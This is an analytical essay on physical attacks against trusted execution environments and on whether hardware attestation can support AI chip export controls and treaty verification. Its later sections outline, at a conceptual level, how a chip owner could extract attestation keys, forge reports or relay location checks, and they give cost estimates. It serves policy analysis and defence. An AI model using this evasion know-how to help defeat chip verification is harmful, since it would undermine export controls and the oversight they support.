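| Replay old data | Not covered | Out of scope |

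AMD's position on passive listening is less well documented than its bulletin suggests. AMD answered TEE.fail by stating that physical attacks are out of scope "as detailed in" the white paper's table. The table has two entries for physical attacks, one for offline analysis of memory chips and one for active corruption of memory while the virtual machine runs. TEE.fail fits neither entry because it only listens to the memory bus. The accompanying text excludes "integrity attacks" on running memory, but TEE.fail attacks confidentiality. AMD probably meant to exclude all attacks on a live bus, and the text mentions the bus, but a careful customer reading the table in 2020 could have concluded that passive listening was in scope.

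Intel was clearer about the limits of its server encryption, which Johnson and colleagues had already published in 2021. In its announcement on TEE.fail, dated 28 October 2025, Intel briefly described the attack and said that it "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". In November, Intel published a technical paper that sets out the limits in more detail and mentions dictionary attacks by name.

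The evidence that Nvidia excludes physical attacks from its threat model is second-hand. Goodin reports that all three companies do so, but the statement Nvidia gave him doesn't use the words "out of scope". In it, Nvidia recommends physical controls "in addition to trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", and says that together they reduce the risk to GPUs. The advice to use TDX is weak, since the relay against Nvidia's attestation began with a key stolen from an Intel server. The customer therefore has to rely on the physical controls, which they cannot inspect.

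Across their statements, the companies argue that few people can reach the memory bus because servers are kept in guarded data centres, and that protecting memory against those few would reduce speed or capacity too much. They also argue that customers gain most from protection against software attackers. They therefore consider it reasonable to design for software attackers and rely on guards to stop physical ones.

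### Guarded data centres

AMD told Goodin that a modern data centre has "multiple layers of security beyond SEV-SNP". This is true of the largest clouds. Goodin, who criticises the vendors throughout his article, calls the defences of Amazon, Microsoft and Google against physical and supply-chain attacks extremely robust.

Guards who keep strangers out of a data centre still have to admit its staff. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers consider rogue cloud employees and data centre technicians realistic attackers. De Meulemeester and colleagues add contractors with access to the racks, who would need only one short visit to install DDRop. However, a technician acting alone would lack control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware. The attack requires one person with both kinds of access, or two people who cooperate, and a well-run provider tries to prevent either situation.

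An attacker can also tamper with the hardware before it reaches the building. Both teams mention supply-chain attacks, such as swapping in a modified memory module during shipping. The provider's own staff would then carry the module past the guards and install it. The attacker would still have to take over the software on whichever server received the module, so this route suits an intelligence service better than a thief.

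The need for both physical and administrative access doesn't protect customers from legal compulsion, because a provider under a court order can use its technicians and administrators together. Goodin considers it unclear whether a government with a valid subpoena could force a cloud provider to attack its own TEEs. A government could often send the order to the customer instead, but the customer would then know about it and could contest it. Customers who use confidential computing to keep that chance to contest lose it if the provider can extract their data in secret.

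The premise also depends on the server being in a guarded building. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user has no way to verify whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". According to Goodin, all three vendors themselves promote TEEs for servers at the edge of the network, which are often in remote places where physical access is among the main threats.

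### The price of full protection

Intel spokesman Jerry Bryant told Goodin that fuller protection against physical attacks on memory would bring "significant trade-offs to Total Cost of Ownership", meaning the cost of buying and running a server. An integrity tree for a terabyte of memory is large enough to support his claim. Bryant added that Intel was still looking for a better balance.

Cost explains why Intel left the protection out, but it has no bearing on how likely an attack is. SGX was also originally meant to resist physical attackers. Goodin writes that Intel first put SGX in client processors to prevent users from building devices that could extract copyrighted material such as high-definition video. The adversary was the computer's owner, and according to Johnson and colleagues, that version protected confidentiality, integrity and freshness against hardware attacks. Intel gave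 up the integrity and freshness protections when it moved SGX to servers with far more memory.

Intel still protects one exposed connection on the same servers, the fast link that carries data between processors in machines with more than one. Johnson and colleagues point out that this link is accessible from outside the processor package, and that attackers could eavesdrop on it, alter its packets or replay old ones. Intel therefore encrypts SGX traffic on the link with a counter-based scheme that also protects integrity and freshness.

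This protection adds little overhead because the link stores nothing. The two processors only have to agree on a counter for the messages between them, whereas memory needs a trustworthy record for every line that a program may read again later. Intel's threat model therefore includes an attacker who probes the link between processors but excludes one who probes the memory wires on the same circuit board. Intel seems to have decided what to protect based on the overhead of the defence, which is a defensible way to design a product. But the argument that servers sit in guarded buildings doesn't explain this choice, because the guards protect both sets of wires equally well.

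AMD also makes this choice product by product. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that the company is building protection against physical attacks into the silicon of its Versal line, part of its reprogrammable-chip business. AMD evidently thinks that some of its customers face physical attackers and will pay for a defence.

Confidential computing customers who would pay for replay protection cannot buy it from Intel or AMD. Cloud providers, who are usually the direct buyers of server processors, have little reason to ask for it, because they would have to pay for the additional memory and the protection would restrict what they could do. Leaving it out also has a benefit for customers, because the integrity tree used to provide it slowed down their programs.

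### What customers gain

AMD introduced SEV-SNP for customers who want to keep their data from the cloud administrator and limit their exposure to bugs in the provider's infrastructure. Protection against software attacks helps these customers a great deal, because an attacker who finds a hypervisor flaw may be able to exploit it remotely on every server that runs that hypervisor, while an attacker with an interposer has to install it in a particular machine.

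Rob Stubbs, a commenter on Schneier's post about TEE.fail, defends excluding physical attackers. He argues that TEEs mainly protect data from malicious code on the same system and confirm what software is running. Protecting a whole server from physical threats, he says, would require the anti-tamper mechanisms of a hardware security module, a specialised device for guarding cryptographic keys.

Asad and colleagues mention an attack in which researchers chained several firmware flaws to extract the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys. The researchers could then forge attestation reports. An expensive defence for the memory bus would not have prevented this, so it makes sense for a vendor to work on the firmware first.

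On Intel, one interposer can affect more than one server's customers, because a single stolen PCK can harm customers who never used the server it came from. On AMD, the damage is closer to one server per interposer, because an attacker who forges measurements with Battering RAM needs an interposer in every machine that presents a forged measurement.

Schneier rejects the premise, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin much the same and was surprised that Intel and AMD exclude it. They are right about customers who buy confidential computing because they do not trust the provider. Customers who trust the provider's management but worry about its bugs still get most of the protection they paid for. Since both kinds of customer buy the same product, the exclusion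 is fair only if the seller makes it clear.

### Promises to customers

De Meulemeester and colleagues write that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider", and The Hacker News uses the same phrase. Vendors have said nearly the same thing.

In AMD's *SEV-SNP Overview* (2021), Singh recommended SEV-SNP for the public cloud and any scenario where "the hosting environment cannot be trusted". The slides specify a malicious hypervisor as the attacker, though most readers would take a hosting environment to include the building and the people in it. In an undated presentation on attestation, AMD titled its threat model "Untrusted Cloud Provider", although it trusted the provider to keep the virtual machine running.

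Intel's technical paper defines TDX as protection from the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the "cloud administrator". This definition is consistent with the paper's later table of physical attacks only if the administrator never opens the server. Intel (2026) goes further in its *2026 Intel Platform Security Report*, a marketing document that advertises "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads". Intel also boasts there that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities than Intel in confidential computing firmware from 2023 to 2025, but that count leaves out attacks on the memory bus.

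Nvidia made the most explicit promise of the three. In October 2025, Goodin quoted the company as claiming protection against cloud providers "or anyone with physical access to the servers". This claim contradicts Nvidia's threat model if, as Goodin reports, that model excludes physical attacks. The H100's sealed package gives the GPU itself some physical protection, but the claim covers the whole server, including the CPU's exposed memory.

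Companies that build services on these products often repeat such promises. Goodin collected examples in the same article and counted more than a dozen further organisations with similar wording. They differ a good deal in how wrong they are:

- Meta, paraphrasing an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, promised protection from anyone "with physical access to the hardware". For the AI features in WhatsApp, it relies on SEV-SNP, which has no such protection while the machine is running. Meta told Goodin that additional measures would prevent a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD hardware.
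- Signal, the maker of a private messenger, assured users that keys protected by SGX were "not accessible to the server owners". On server SGX, WireTap and Battering RAM both gave an attacker in the owner's position access to such keys.
- Anthropic wrote that the enclave in a possible design for confidential chats "includes protections against physical attacks". This is literally true, because memory encryption defeats a cold boot attack, but a reader would hardly guess how little it covers.
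- Microsoft's marketing describes the benefits of TEEs at length without mentioning the exclusion.

Goodin seems too harsh in also listing Cloudflare, which uses AMD's memory encryption to protect data if someone steals a server. A thief who unplugs a server and carries it away gets at most one copy of the ciphertext, and both vendors claim to cover this case. Goodin notes that the encryption is deterministic and that TEE.fail did not test it, but deterministic encryption would be a problem only if the thief had first recorded the memory bus while the server was running.

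Intel and AMD published these limits in 2021 and 2020 respectively, but Intel put its warning about confidentiality in a footnote to a table, and AMD put its exclusion in one paragraph and one table row. To check Meta's promise, a WhatsApp user would have to find out which processor the service uses, find AMD's white paper, and know that an interposer counts as manipulating the "DDR bus". Most users can't do this, although engineers at a cloud provider can.

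### One company in two roles

Asad and colleagues also use their distinction between a trusted host and a distrusted operator to respond to the charge that excluding physical attackers defeats the purpose of the product. They acknowledge that in today's clouds the two are typically the same company. In their view, attacks such as TEE.fail and Battering RAM confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model.

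The reply works if the administrators who control the hypervisor cannot enter the server halls, and the technicians who can enter have no administrator passwords. Without confidential computing, one dishonest administrator could copy a customer's memory without entering the server hall. With confidential computing, that administrator needs a technician to install a device that a colleague might find. All of the interposer attacks of 2025 and 2026 require both control of privileged software and access to the hardware, so separating the two roles is an obstacle to a dishonest employee.

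Separating the two groups of staff does not stop the company itself. Managers who want a customer's data, or have to hand it over, can give orders to both groups. The customer also cannot check that the groups are separate, because an attestation covers the chip and its software but not the provider's staff rules. A provider's promise not to attack its own hardware is an administrative safeguard, like the older ones that Asad and colleagues criticise as "administrative rather than cryptographic".

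The customer still gains some protection. To read the memory of many confidential virtual machines, a provider would have to buy devices, install them in many servers and rely on everyone involved to stay silent, which is riskier than running a command. How much this deters the provider depends on the value of the data and on how many servers it needs to open, which may be only one if it has a stolen Intel key.

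The distinction disappears when a single person or a small, loyal team owns the server and runs its software. It would also offer little protection against an owner of AI chips who wanted to hide their computations, because the technicians and administrators would both work for that owner.

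## The chip owner as adversary in AI chip governance

Chip governance means using features of AI chips to enforce or verify rules on where the chips are and what they compute. The rules might come from an export control, a domestic law or a future treaty. In each case, someone off-site relies on the chips to report accurately or to block forbidden work, and the chips' owner is best placed to interfere.

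### What a chip would report or enforce

The simplest thing a chip can report is its location. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around this by shipping chips through other countries. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a chip able to prove its location would give honest owners a cheap way to show that they still have what they bought. One method is to time the chip's signed reply to a question. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the question was sent can have come from at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

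Other proposals would check which chips an owner has and how many of them work together. The number of chips limits how much the owner can compute. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so 10,000 of them can do about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is just under 10^26, the threshold above which developers had to report training runs under a US executive order revoked in January 2025. An owner who hid another 2,000 chips could exceed that threshold. O’Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips, which could confirm or limit the size of a cluster.

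A regulator may also want to know what the chips computed. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed using a TEE for this. A developer could then prove how much computation a training run took, or which data went into it, without handing over the data.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three designs for counting operations on the chip itself. The first scatters small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add about half a percent to the 80 billion transistors of an H100. The second puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The third and cheapest reuses the performance counters that an H100 already has.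 Ansari considers this design the weakest against a hostile owner because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

Finally, a chip could enforce a rule by working only while it holds a valid licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. CNAS compares this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Unlike a location report, which is useful only if somebody acts on it, an expired licence would stop the chip even in a country that admits no inspectors.

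These mechanisms differ widely in maturity. Ansari rates 20 of them on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and some of the most mature need no special chip. Cloud providers already record, for billing, who used how many chips and for how long. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on an owner who disguises the work. Ansari therefore rates it as deployable now among cooperative clouds, but as needing some engineering before it can be used against evasion. Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D".

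CNAS wrote in January 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features needed for chip governance. It also warned that the commercial versions were not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. WireTap and TEE.fail confirmed this weakness almost two years later. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden these versions, and Ansari still used that estimate in April 2026.

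### Two threat models

Confidential computing and chip governance can use the same hardware features, but they face different attackers. The table compares a customer of a large cloud with a government that relies on reports from someone else's chips.

| | Confidential computing in a large cloud | Chip governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hardware | The provider, in a guarded building | The owner whose conduct is in question |
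| For how long | Minutes or hours, for a technician or intruder | Years |
| Attacker's budget | Usually that of a few dishonest employees | Anything from a trading company's to a state's |
| Units to practise on | Servers the attacker buys | All the owner's chips, and any others on the market |
| Who could notice | Colleagues and the provider's security staff | Mostly people who work for the owner |
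| Who suffers | The customer, and the provider's reputation | A government or treaty partner elsewhere |
| What the attacker gains | The customer's data | The use or sale of chips in ways the rules forbid |

Money is a smaller difference between the two columns than it once was, because the interposers of 2025 and 2026 cost so little. Time and privacy matter more. A technician who wants to install an interposer has to work unobserved and then explain why a server went down. An owner can shut down any server, work on it for months and put everything back before a visitor arrives.

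Having spare chips to practice on matters most for attacks that can destroy the hardware, such as opening an H100's sealed package. A thief who wants the data on one particular rented GPU gets one attempt. An owner of 10,000 GPUs could ruin 50 while learning the technique and lose only half a percent of the fleet.

The two settings also differ in who wants secrecy. A cloud customer has data to hide and the attacker wants to read it. In chip governance the owner has the data to hide, often for good commercial reasons, and O'Gara and colleagues insist that any mechanism must protect it from the verifier. An owner who attacks their own chip wants it to produce a false attestation. They have little interest in reading its memory, except to find a signing key, so an attack that leaks a customer's records is of limited use to them.

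Some of the differences favour the defender, though. A thief needs to steal a hospital's records only once. Someone hiding 2,000 smuggled GPUs under a system of daily checks would have to produce 730,000 convincing reports a year, and a single contradiction could prompt an inspection. Software can automate the reports, so this is less work than it sounds, but the deception still has to last as long as the owner uses the chips. Regulators can also tolerate some failures, whereas a hospital can't undo a leak. An export control that misses one smuggled chip in ten still makes it harder to assemble a large cluster.

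Vendors exclude physical attackers because they assume that whoever houses the chips wants to prevent tampering. This is usually true of a cloud provider, which would lose customers if tampering exposed their data, so it pays for locks and cameras and monitors its own technicians. But a smuggler makes money only if the checks on the chips fail, and a government secretly breaking a treaty also needs them to fail. Their data centres may have equally good locks and cameras, but these would keep inspectors out and let people tamper with the chips undisturbed.

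### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have focused on where chips are located. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, responds to the smuggling of AI chips to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern.

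That term is broad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post whose author admits to having no legal experience, quotes the definition, which covers security mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware as well as physical ones, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. "Attestation" here seems to mean a company's own assurance, not a report signed by hardware. According to Rehman, one option is enough and the Commerce Department chooses it, so the law could take effect without a change to any chip.

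Commerce would have a year from enactment to impose this first requirement, compared with 180 days in the 2025 text. It would have to use techniques already feasible on the day of enactment, which excludes the hardened chips that CNAS had in mind. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and then up to two more in which it "may" require them, where the earlier text said "shall". If the law took effect in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until December 2030, if they do at all.

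The bill anticipates tampering. Within a year, Commerce would have to issue a rule requiring that it be told whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. The rule would cover evidence that someone has disabled, spoofed or falsified the mechanism, and would allow reasonable time for repairs. It would help against crude interference, but tampering can be reported only if someone notices it, and the people closest to the chip may be the ones who tampered with it.

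The bill is now close to becoming law. By July 2026 there was a move to add it and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed, and that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December the final text had not come out, so the definition and deadlines may still differ from those in the committee's version.

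The chip industry opposed the bill at first. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do it. He said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm.

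Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia made it more believable less than three weeks later by requiring some of its customers to use a tracking tool. Foster's and the association's positions also conflict less than they appear to. Tracking chips is feasible with little more than software and an internet connection if the owner cooperates, but it is much harder if the owner is trying to deceive the tracker. Neither Foster's remarks nor the association's objection distinguishes between these cases. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before a chip could connect.

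### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as a monitoring service for data centres. In December 2025 Nvidia described it as an opt-in product that customers install themselves to track power use, temperature and errors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that the tool is weak against smuggling because smugglers need not opt in. Nvidia also said at the time that the software could not switch chips off.

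On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive Jensen Huang was due to face Congress, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are younger cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and that it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is only about as many as one leading developer might use to train a model, according to O'Gara and colleagues in 2025.

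According to Nvidia's technical description of the identity check, the customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent gets a signed attestation report from the GPU and sends it to Nvidia's remote attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It supports only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, so an H100 can appear in the inventory, but this check can't verify its identity.

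Nvidia says much less about location. Customers can view their GPUs by "compute zone", a group of servers enrolled in the same physical or cloud location, but the zone could be just a label the customer chose. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system judges location from server data and communication delays. If so, it is closer to a real test, but in its announcement Nvidia neither mentions delays nor claims that the tool would withstand tampering by a customer. The agent is open-source software, so customers can easily inspect it, but it runs on a server that a dishonest customer would control.

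### Three kinds of owner

How much this matters depends on the owner. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, while Ansari sorts adversaries into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and states. Both scales are needed because a small trading company may break promises that a large state would keep.

A compliant cloud abroad has good reason to make location checks work. Rules that Commerce issued in November 2026 require companies to get a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at a US reseller with a hub in Malaysia, who complains about the extra hurdle but says his company will adopt the tool if it helps customers get approval. Proof of location has commercial value for such businesses. A cloud like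 this resembles the provider that Intel and AMD assume in their threat models, so software plus an occasional audit is probably enough.

The chip owner's customers may be a bigger problem than the owner. If a Chinese developer rents GPUs in Malaysia through a front company, the chips never move and every location report is true. The new Commerce rules target this kind of remote access. Cloud providers can check their customers' identities, but Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one provider can spread the work over several others.

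**A diverting reseller** buys chips for an approved destination and sells them on. The reseller may hold them for only a few weeks, while the final buyer keeps them for years. Either could easily afford an interposer, since a server with eight AI GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the reseller may not need to tamper with anything. It can leave the software off, or say that the servers are in storage or broken. The regulator therefore has to treat a lack of response as a warning. The reporting rule in the Chip Security Act would at least make that possible.

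Audits help against a reseller only if the reseller can't prepare for them. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors also arrive at random or at very short notice. A reseller who knows the date could borrow similar servers for the day. Detection also comes late. By the time a missing report leads to a visit, the chips may be in China and the reseller, if it was a shell company, may have closed. Fines and loss of supply deter a business that wants to keep trading, but they don't bring back the chips or stop the new owner from using them.

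**A state** can pay for specialised laboratories, buy chips just to take them apart, and order everyone involved to keep quiet. Its response to being caught depends on what it has agreed to. A government that receives chips smuggled past another country's export controls has made no promise about them, so it may not care if a chip shows signs of tampering. Only a mechanism that makes the chip stop working is likely to hold it back.

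A government that has signed a treaty wants to appear compliant, because it could lose the agreement if it is caught violating it. Ansari argues that hardware for this setting need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as with the seals that international nuclear inspectors use. CNAS likewise thinks that such traces could be enough where occasional inspections are possible. O'Gara and colleagues call for stronger protection, against physical attackers potentially up to the level of states. They disagree partly because the mechanisms have different purposes. Traces of tampering can support a report that someone will later check, but they can't enforce a licence on a chip that is never inspected.

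Treaties raise a further difficulty because the parties may not trust the same chipmaker. In cloud computing, a bank and its provider can usually both trust Intel, but a government under inspection might suspect that an American chip reports more than the treaty allows, or that the US government could switch it off. The inspected government would want to examine the mechanism closely, and much of what it learned would also help it cheat.

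Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, are also the least mature. CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four. If serious work had begun in April 2026, chips with these mechanisms would be common between late 2031 and 2034. Chips sold before then would lack these protections. They include the chips in computers being smuggled into China, a practice Huang acknowledged to senators in December.

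## Whether the attacks defeat chip governance mechanisms

Export controls and treaties would both need chips to report truthfully while a possible cheat holds them. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 suggest that today's chips can't do this. The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. Chip governance relies on signed statements from hardware that the adversary holds.
2. Whoever holds the hardware can carry out the physical attacks that vendors exclude from their threat models.
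3. These attacks are cheap.
4. One successful attack yields any number of false statements.

It follows that the attestation in ordinary commercial chips cannot support chip governance.

All four premises hold for an Intel server in its owner's basement if the verifier accepts an attestation quote from any genuine machine. They are less certain to hold for the GPUs that governments most want to check.

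### Who holds the hardware

Many AI chips are in the data centres of large cloud companies, and the developers whose training runs interest regulators only rent them. These developers can't put an interposer under a memory module because the cloud company's guards keep them away from the hardware. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that customers have to trust cloud providers to secure the hardware against physical attack. For this reason, it describes Microsoft's and Google's confidential computing services as joint products of a chip maker and a cloud operator.

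A regulator who relies on a cloud company's guards is trusting the company, and could also ask it for billing records. Attestation would still add details about the workload that those records lack, but the regulator first needs to know that the chip is in a guarded building. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a TDX quote from Google Cloud carries no signature from Google. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with a TDX server can run that firmware elsewhere and get a quote that looks the same. Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations do carry the operator's signature, and Google was reportedly working on a way to link its machines to their quotes.

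Guards don't prevent physical attacks when the cloud company itself is the suspect, as a small cloud company abroad might be under export rules. Under a treaty, the inspected government could order cloud companies on its territory to cooperate with it. The objection to the first premise therefore applies to dishonest tenants, but not to dishonest owners or states.

### Server memory and the GPU's package

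The cheap attacks work through a server's memory slots. An H100 keeps its main memory inside its package and its identity key in fuses on the chip, so a memory-slot interposer can't reach either. The published prices, from $50 to $1,000, are therefore a poor guide to the cost of extracting a GPU's key.

Public knowledge about physical attacks on GPUs is more general. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, covers physical side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from effects such as power use, and fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to cause an exploitable error. Attackers often inject faults into CPUs with physical glitches, but on GPUs they frequently use voltage and frequency controls that software can reach. The survey also cites research on electromagnetic side channels in Nvidia GPUs. Such work shows that GPUs can leak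 information, but it doesn't establish how much it would cost to extract an H100's identity key.

Ansari thinks a well-funded group outside government could measure the power use or emissions of small cryptographic circuits with tools on sale today, and that a state laboratory could open chips and probe or edit individual wires. He also quotes a RAND report's statement that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", because Nvidia designed them for multi-tenant clouds.

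A key kept on the chip is not necessarily safe. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists as an assumption that nobody with physical access can extract a chip's root secret "cheaply" or "easily". The assumption may be true of Nvidia's GPUs, but the TEE.fail researchers did not need to test it because they could borrow a genuine GPU report. The fact that they did not attack the GPU's key is therefore weak evidence that the key is safe.

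The second and third premises are therefore well supported for server processors but unproven for GPUs. A pessimist can reply that an owner will attack the weakest component a mechanism depends on, and for many mechanisms that is the server's processor.

### One key, many statements

One stolen key can undermine trust in every machine of the same kind, because a verifier can't identify which quotes were signed with it. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) calls this "break once, run everywhere".

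This is a problem for verifiers that accept any genuine chip, but a regulator could be stricter. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes creating a central registry of exported chips and their owners, and registering chips at specific locations. If one chip's identity were then used for 2,000 GPUs, or in two countries at once, the regulator would notice and could ask the manufacturer to revoke the key.

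A registry stops an owner from reporting chips that don't exist, but it doesn't stop the owner from making false reports about registered ones. An owner could extract the key from a registered server, use it to sign false reports, and keep the server's real reports from leaving the building. The regulator would receive only one set of reports for that server, from the expected place and with the expected measurement, so it would find no duplicate and have no reason to revoke anything.

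The registry does still raise the price, because the owner now needs a separate key for every server they want to lie about.

### A cost comparison for 10,000 chips

Suppose an owner wants to make false statements about 10,000 GPUs. The following figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements:

- The GPUs cost $30,000 each and sit eight to a server, which makes $300 million of GPUs in 1,250 servers.
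- The equipment for stealing a processor's key costs $1,000, and skilled labour costs $100 an hour.
- Stealing one processor's key takes two hours, including shutting down and reassembling the server. The attack itself takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.
- Each server has one attestation identity.
- Extracting a GPU's key without destroying the GPU is possible and costs $2,000. This is a guess, since no public price exists.
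- The cost of developing each attack is left out.

| What the verifier accepts | Keys needed | Total cost | Cost per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quote from any genuine server | 1 | $1,200 | $0.12 |
| One quote from each registered server | 1,250 | $251,000 | About $25 |
| One signature from each registered GPU | 10,000 | $20 million | $2,000 |

The registry of servers makes cheating about 200 times as expensive, but the total is still less than 0.1% of the price of the GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a mechanism can be worth having if it makes evasion more costly, even if it doesn't make it impossible. A cost of $25 per GPU would deter nobody. The owner would worry more about the 2,500 hours of work, which would involve many servers and probably several employees, any of whom might talk.

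Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to probe or edit thousands of chips one at a time. This is probably right about methods that require opening every package, but it doesn't apply to interposers. If obtaining each GPU's key really cost $2,000, it would add about 7% to the price of the GPUs, which a determined government might well pay.

For GPUs, the price of an attack may matter less than whether the chip survives it. Each registered GPU has its own key, so an owner who ruins a GPU to extract its key can forge attestations only for a GPU that no longer works. That doesn't help someone who wants to keep computing in secret. The attack in the last row of the table becomes a threat only if someone finds a method that leaves the chip intact.

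Ansari worries more about a back door inserted during design, packaging or manufacture. It could affect a whole production run, so one success would again yield many false statements, this time from GPUs.

### Which mechanisms trust the broken component

Different governance mechanisms depend on different parts of a server, but the pessimistic argument makes no distinction between kinds of attestation. The interposer attacks matter most for mechanisms that rely on the server processor's memory or on the keys used there.

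| Mechanism | Does it trust the server's processor? | Direct effect of the interposer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Location check signed by the GPU | No | None shown |
| Workload report from the host's CVM | Yes | The owner can falsify it |
| Operating licence checked inside the GPU | Only if renewal depends on a report from the processor | None on the check itself |

### A location check signed by the GPU

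A landmark server at a known place times the GPU's signed reply to a random number. If the round trip takes time t and light travels at speed c, the distance d to the GPU satisfies:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so a round trip of 1 millisecond gives a maximum distance of 150 kilometres. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum to about 100 kilometres. The vacuum figure is safer to use against an adversary, who could send a radio signal through air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum.

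The host computer relays the messages, but it can't sign a reply without the GPU's key. It can delay a reply, which makes the GPU look farther away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could also use faster connections to make a chip appear closer. Faster connections remove ordinary network delay, but they can't return a reply sooner than light could make the trip.

The timing from each landmark places the GPU within a circle around that landmark, so the GPU must be where the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the method on a cloud machine, with 11 data centre sites around the world as decoys. The timings were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the decoys. The other two remained possible, so this kind of check may establish a region but not an address.

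Honest replies vary in speed, and the verifier has to accept the slower ones too. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, calculate how far away a chip could hide within that allowance:

hidden distance = speed of light in fibre × (slowest accepted reply − fastest honest reply) / 2

Each millisecond of timing allowance can hide about 100 kilometres of distance. In a simulation of an ordinary 5G connection, the allowance was 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide a chip nearly 4,000 kilometres away. A low-delay form of 5G reduced it to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. The simulation included only one device on an otherwise empty network, so real allowances could be larger. The proposed design puts the radio inside the GPU's package so that the timed message never passes through the host.

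The bound locates the key, and it locates the GPU only if the key exists nowhere else. If the owner has copied the key to a computer next to the landmark, that computer can answer in time while the GPU is on another continent. Better timing doesn't help, because the computer's replies are both fast and valid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls key extraction the main security issue for location checks. Rajaraman and colleagues let their adversary control the host, the network and the power supply, but they assume that the GPU's package resists tampering.

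None of the interposer attacks copied a GPU's key, so they don't defeat a location check that the GPU signs. The missing link between a GPU and its host doesn't defeat the check either, because the regulator wants to know where the GPU is, not which computer it serves. If the server's processor signed replies to the check instead, an owner with a stolen Intel key could sign them from anywhere.

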